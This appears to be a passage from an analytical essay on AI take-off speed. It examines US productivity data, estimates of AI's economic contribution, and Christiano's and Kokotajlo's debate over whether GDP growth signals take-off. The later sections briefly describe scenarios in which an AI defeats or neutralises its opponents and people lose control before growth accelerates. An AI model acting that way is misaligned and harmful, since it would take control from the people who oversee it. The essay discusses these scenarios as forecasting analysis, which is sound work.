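AI might shorten this wait by finding a change in the blood or on a scan that predicts whether the disease will return. Regulators already approve some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Researchers would still have to follow one group of patients for years to show that the early sign was reliable, but they could then use it to test later drugs. Stored blood samples and scans from old trials could help if the new drug worked in a similar way to the old ones.

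## National productivity figures and what they say about take-off

National statistics are available much sooner than five-year survival rates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of labour productivity about five weeks after each quarter ends, and a boom like the one in the composite scene would almost certainly show up in it. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the American economy. If factories tripled their output in a year and nothing else changed, national output would rise by about 20% at the old prices.

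Gains in farming and health care would be much harder to spot. Farming is about 1% of the American economy, so doubling the harvest would add only about 1% to output. The bureau's headline figure covers *nonfarm business*, which excludes farms as well as the government and non-profit organisations that together run most American hospitals. Even in total output (GDP), statisticians count the treatment that people pay for and not the years of life they gain, so a cheap pill that replaced months of chemotherapy could make the economy look smaller.

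### The latest figures

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, The Tribune reported in November. Businesses raised output at a 3.7% rate, while hours worked rose at only 0.1%. Economists had expected productivity growth of 2.8%, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

A single quarter is weak evidence, because the rate swings widely. It was 0.8% in the first quarter, and in November the bureau raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. It had not revised the third-quarter figure by 5 December. Growth over longer periods is steadier:

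| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The 1996–2004 figure covers all business, including farms, and comes from *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), published by the San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank. Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but the recent rate is ordinary for the post-war period and well below that of the internet boom.

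Productivity has grown much more slowly in Europe than in the United States. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that output per hour rose by 0.9% in total in the euro area between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. European firms could buy the same chatbots, and in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of businesses said they used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The gap is therefore a reason to look for causes particular to each region, such as the rise in European energy prices in 2022. But the comparison ends before coding agents became common, and American firms may use AI more intensively.

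### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of customer-support agents, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's gains had started to show. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had grown strongly. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. In his view, the economy was leaving the early part of the J-curve, when firms pay for reorganisation, and entering a "harvest phase".

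The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that spending on data centres could have raised output without making AI users more productive. It adds that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

Later data have weakened his case. He relied on economic growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* table now shows business output, a slightly different measure, growing only 2.2% in that quarter. The new job count may also be too low, which would make productivity look higher than it was. The bureau corrects its job figures using state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Many firms leave unauthorised immigrants out of those reports but include them when they tell the bureau how many people they employ, so the correction may have removed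 jobs that really existed. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) warns that this could bias the estimates.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), he argues that firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected customers to return, and have since let the extra workers go. Output has grown about as fast as it did in 2013–2019, while hours worked have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

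Luck also compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus staff slowed their hiring most after 2022. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries slowed their hiring or became more productive. But his industry data end in 2024, so they can't show the effect of newer systems. His explanation also becomes less convincing the longer the speed-up lasts, because a firm can let surplus staff go only once.

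Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, takes a position between Brynjolfsson's and Luck's. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, he notes that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, and this faster growth began when AI investment was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers into better-run firms. AI may have begun to contribute since then.

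Syverson also found larger improvements in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though he warns that leaving out an awkward case is risky. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries using more AI tended to grow faster, but that this explained little of the national speed-up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the central bank, similarly attributes most of the speed-up to causes that came before generative AI.

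Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, is one of the few people to have estimated AI's contribution to productivity growth. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Productivity has risen by nearly 15% over that period, about four points more than it would have at the old 1.5% rate. By his estimate, AI would account for roughly an eighth of the extra growth.

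### Growth after allowing for harder work

Total factor productivity (TFP) should be a better gauge of technology, but it also rises when a firm works its existing staff and machines harder. A bakery that runs its ovens for two extra hours a day makes more bread with the same ovens. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove this effect in its *utilisation-adjusted* TFP. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

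The San Francisco Fed's newer table runs to the middle of 2026. Averaging its last four quarterly rates gives this breakdown of the year's labour productivity growth:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and machines | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

On these figures, technology contributed nothing to growth that year. The table predates November's upward revision of second-quarter growth, which might raise the third row by about 0.2 points. That row is the least certain because nobody directly observes how hard people and machines work. The San Francisco Fed infers this largely from changes in how long each person works, and an error there would directly affect the estimate for technology.

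A year is also too short to settle the question. Syverson looked at a longer period and found that growth in both TFP and labour productivity had sped up, though he did not discuss the adjustment for harder work. The data make it hard to argue that AI is already producing a national boom, but they don't show that it is making the economy less efficient.

### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Offices had been buying computers for years, yet American productivity was growing by only about 1.5% a year. Growth sped up in the mid-1990s, but economists recognised the surge only after it was well under way, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

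People who expect large gains from AI often hope for a J-curve, in which productivity figures are weak at first and a boom follows. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that statistics can understate the benefits of a new technology for well over a decade while firms reorganise. As in manufacturing, weak figures are therefore consistent with either a delayed boom or no boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

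Luck doubts that the comparison with the 1980s fits. Between 1987 and 1995 Americans worked more hours each year, while recently hours have barely grown. Even if the comparison does fit, the earlier case offers little support for a fast take-off. The boom came eight or nine years after Solow's remark, and at its height productivity grew by 3.3% a year.

Larger changes are also noticed sooner. A rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year is smaller than the usual swing from one quarter to the next, so economists may argue about it for years. They would notice a 20% rise in output at once, even if their estimate of it was off by several points.

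### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

The best-known cautious forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. He first circulated it that year and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The paper uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that a technology's effect on national productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks it affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

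Acemoglu started from earlier research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%.

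The gain over ten years is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had mostly tested tasks that were easy to learn and to check. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell to about 0.53%.

The formula gives very different answers with other inputs. The rows below the first are illustrations.

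| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, and many can now finish a task that a chatbot could only help with. This would raise both inputs. But a firm saves money only if it uses the system and doesn't spend the saved time checking the results, so the savings may have grown much less than the systems' abilities.

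Later forecasts differ widely. The US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, close to Acemoglu's figure, according to BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that the models of the time could add 1.1 points to TFP growth and 1.8 points to labour productivity growth. It used the same formula as Acemoglu, but estimated time savings from conversations with Claude. In early 2026 it lowered the labour productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, after allowing for tasks the AI gets wrong.

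Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but Furman's forecast is similar. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

A larger source of disagreement is the kind of AI each forecast assumes. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that low estimates consider only recent models, while high ones assume AI that matches general human abilities and improves itself. Acemoglu's method also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with his paper, and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth.

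That criticism is fair if readers take the estimate as a forecast of everything AI will do, but less damaging if they take it as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 could do as firms gradually adopted it. Either way, Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, so it can't be used to judge whether a take-off is likely. If AI did every task at no cost, for example, the formula would give a gain of exactly 100%, which is plainly wrong.

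### How far growth is from a four-year doubling

Christiano defines a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year. American business output has grown by about 2.5% a year since late 2019, a rate that doubles it in 28 years. Hours worked have grown by only 0.4% a year, so nearly all the extra growth would have to come from productivity. Productivity would need to rise by about 18% a year, eight times as fast as it has since 2019.

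Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't rule out a fast take-off, because growth could accelerate quickly. For example, world output could grow by 3% in 2026, and the growth rate could then rise by the same multiple every year.

| Growth rate each year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6% | 12% | 24% | 48% | Four-year doubling, by the end of 2030 |
| Triples | 9% | 27% | 81% | 243% | Four-year doubling, by the end of 2029 |
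| Rises sevenfold | 21% | 147% | | | One-year doubling, in 2028 |

The top two rows are slow take-offs by Christiano's definition, although both would be far faster than anything in economic history. Growth in 2026 is the same in all three rows, but the differences would be obvious a year later, since even 6% would match the world's rebound from the pandemic in 2021.

Current growth figures are evidence against combining an early date for the strongest AI with a gradual take-off. Christiano's view requires a visible acceleration before the decisive system arrives, but if that system is ten years away, growth in 2026 should still be ordinary. If it arrives at the end of 2029, after a four-year doubling of output, growth of about 3% in 2026 would have to be followed by three years of growth at 25% a year.

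National productivity figures don't help us choose between Yudkowsky and the people who think AI is a normal technology, because both expect ordinary growth now. The figures are more informative about the short lag in the composite scene. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, yet American productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Systems with remarkable abilities in some fields have not brought large gains across the economy within months of their release. A system that could also run a factory might bring such gains that quickly, and the statistics can't rule that out.

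### Kokotajlo's case against using GDP

Some researchers think economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that what matters most is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could happen years before growth accelerates, because an AI might defeat its opponents faster than a useful product can spread through the economy.

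Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and the Philippines and dominated the world's oceans, and other peoples would already have found this very hard to reverse. World economic growth began to pick up strongly only around 1850. He admits this is a loose analogy, and other cases might point the other way.

Christiano also describes two futures in which growth would mislead an observer. In one, products take several years to reach customers. Everyone can see weaker AI becoming profitable and is alarmed about what may follow, but world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with no period of 30% growth in between. People have plenty of warning, yet the take-off is fast by his definition.

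In the other case, a government brings together the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to change the economy much at first. Economic output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the take-off counts as slow even though people lose control early and with little warning.

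Christiano was not persuaded when he and Kokotajlo discussed the argument. He thought AI products would be much quicker to develop than earlier ones, so companies could put them to use in the months or years before a much better version appeared. The spread of coding agents in early 2026 supports him for software, but the slow stages of drug trials and factory building support Kokotajlo.

If regulation holds AI back as much as Yudkowsky expects, people could have very strong AI tools for years without becoming much richer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that such a future needs its own name, since AI would have advanced gradually without the growth that Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires.

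### A gradual take-off that looks sudden

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that, even without regulation, steady growth in a small AI sector could double world output in one year before any four-year doubling. Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI simply adds its output to what people produce, and that AI output triples every year. Total output then first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to three times as much, raising the total from two units to four.

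Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of what people did, so the total was about 1.01 units. AI alone therefore nearly doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in what people produce would take it past double. So the four-year doubling comes first if AI output grows less than roughly threefold a year, and the one-year doubling comes first if it grows faster.

Christiano thought AI output was then growing somewhat more than threefold a year, and he raised his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was for scenarios close to the line between slow and fast take-off. He put the chance of a truly abrupt change below 10%.

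He still expected a slower take-off, mainly because he thought AI and people produce more together than separately. A programmer with an AI agent may get more done than the two would apart, so AI would raise output well before it could replace anyone. A commenter disagreed, citing Amdahl's law. The commenter argued that an AI that needs a person at every step can't go much faster than the person, so the large gains arrive only when the person is no longer needed.

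Christiano thought the biggest question was how much money AI would earn before it transformed the economy. If annual revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first, he thought a slow take-off would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood would depend on how people valued investments in future AI. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.02% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach about $540 billion at the end of 2028 and nearly $15 trillion at the end of 2031.
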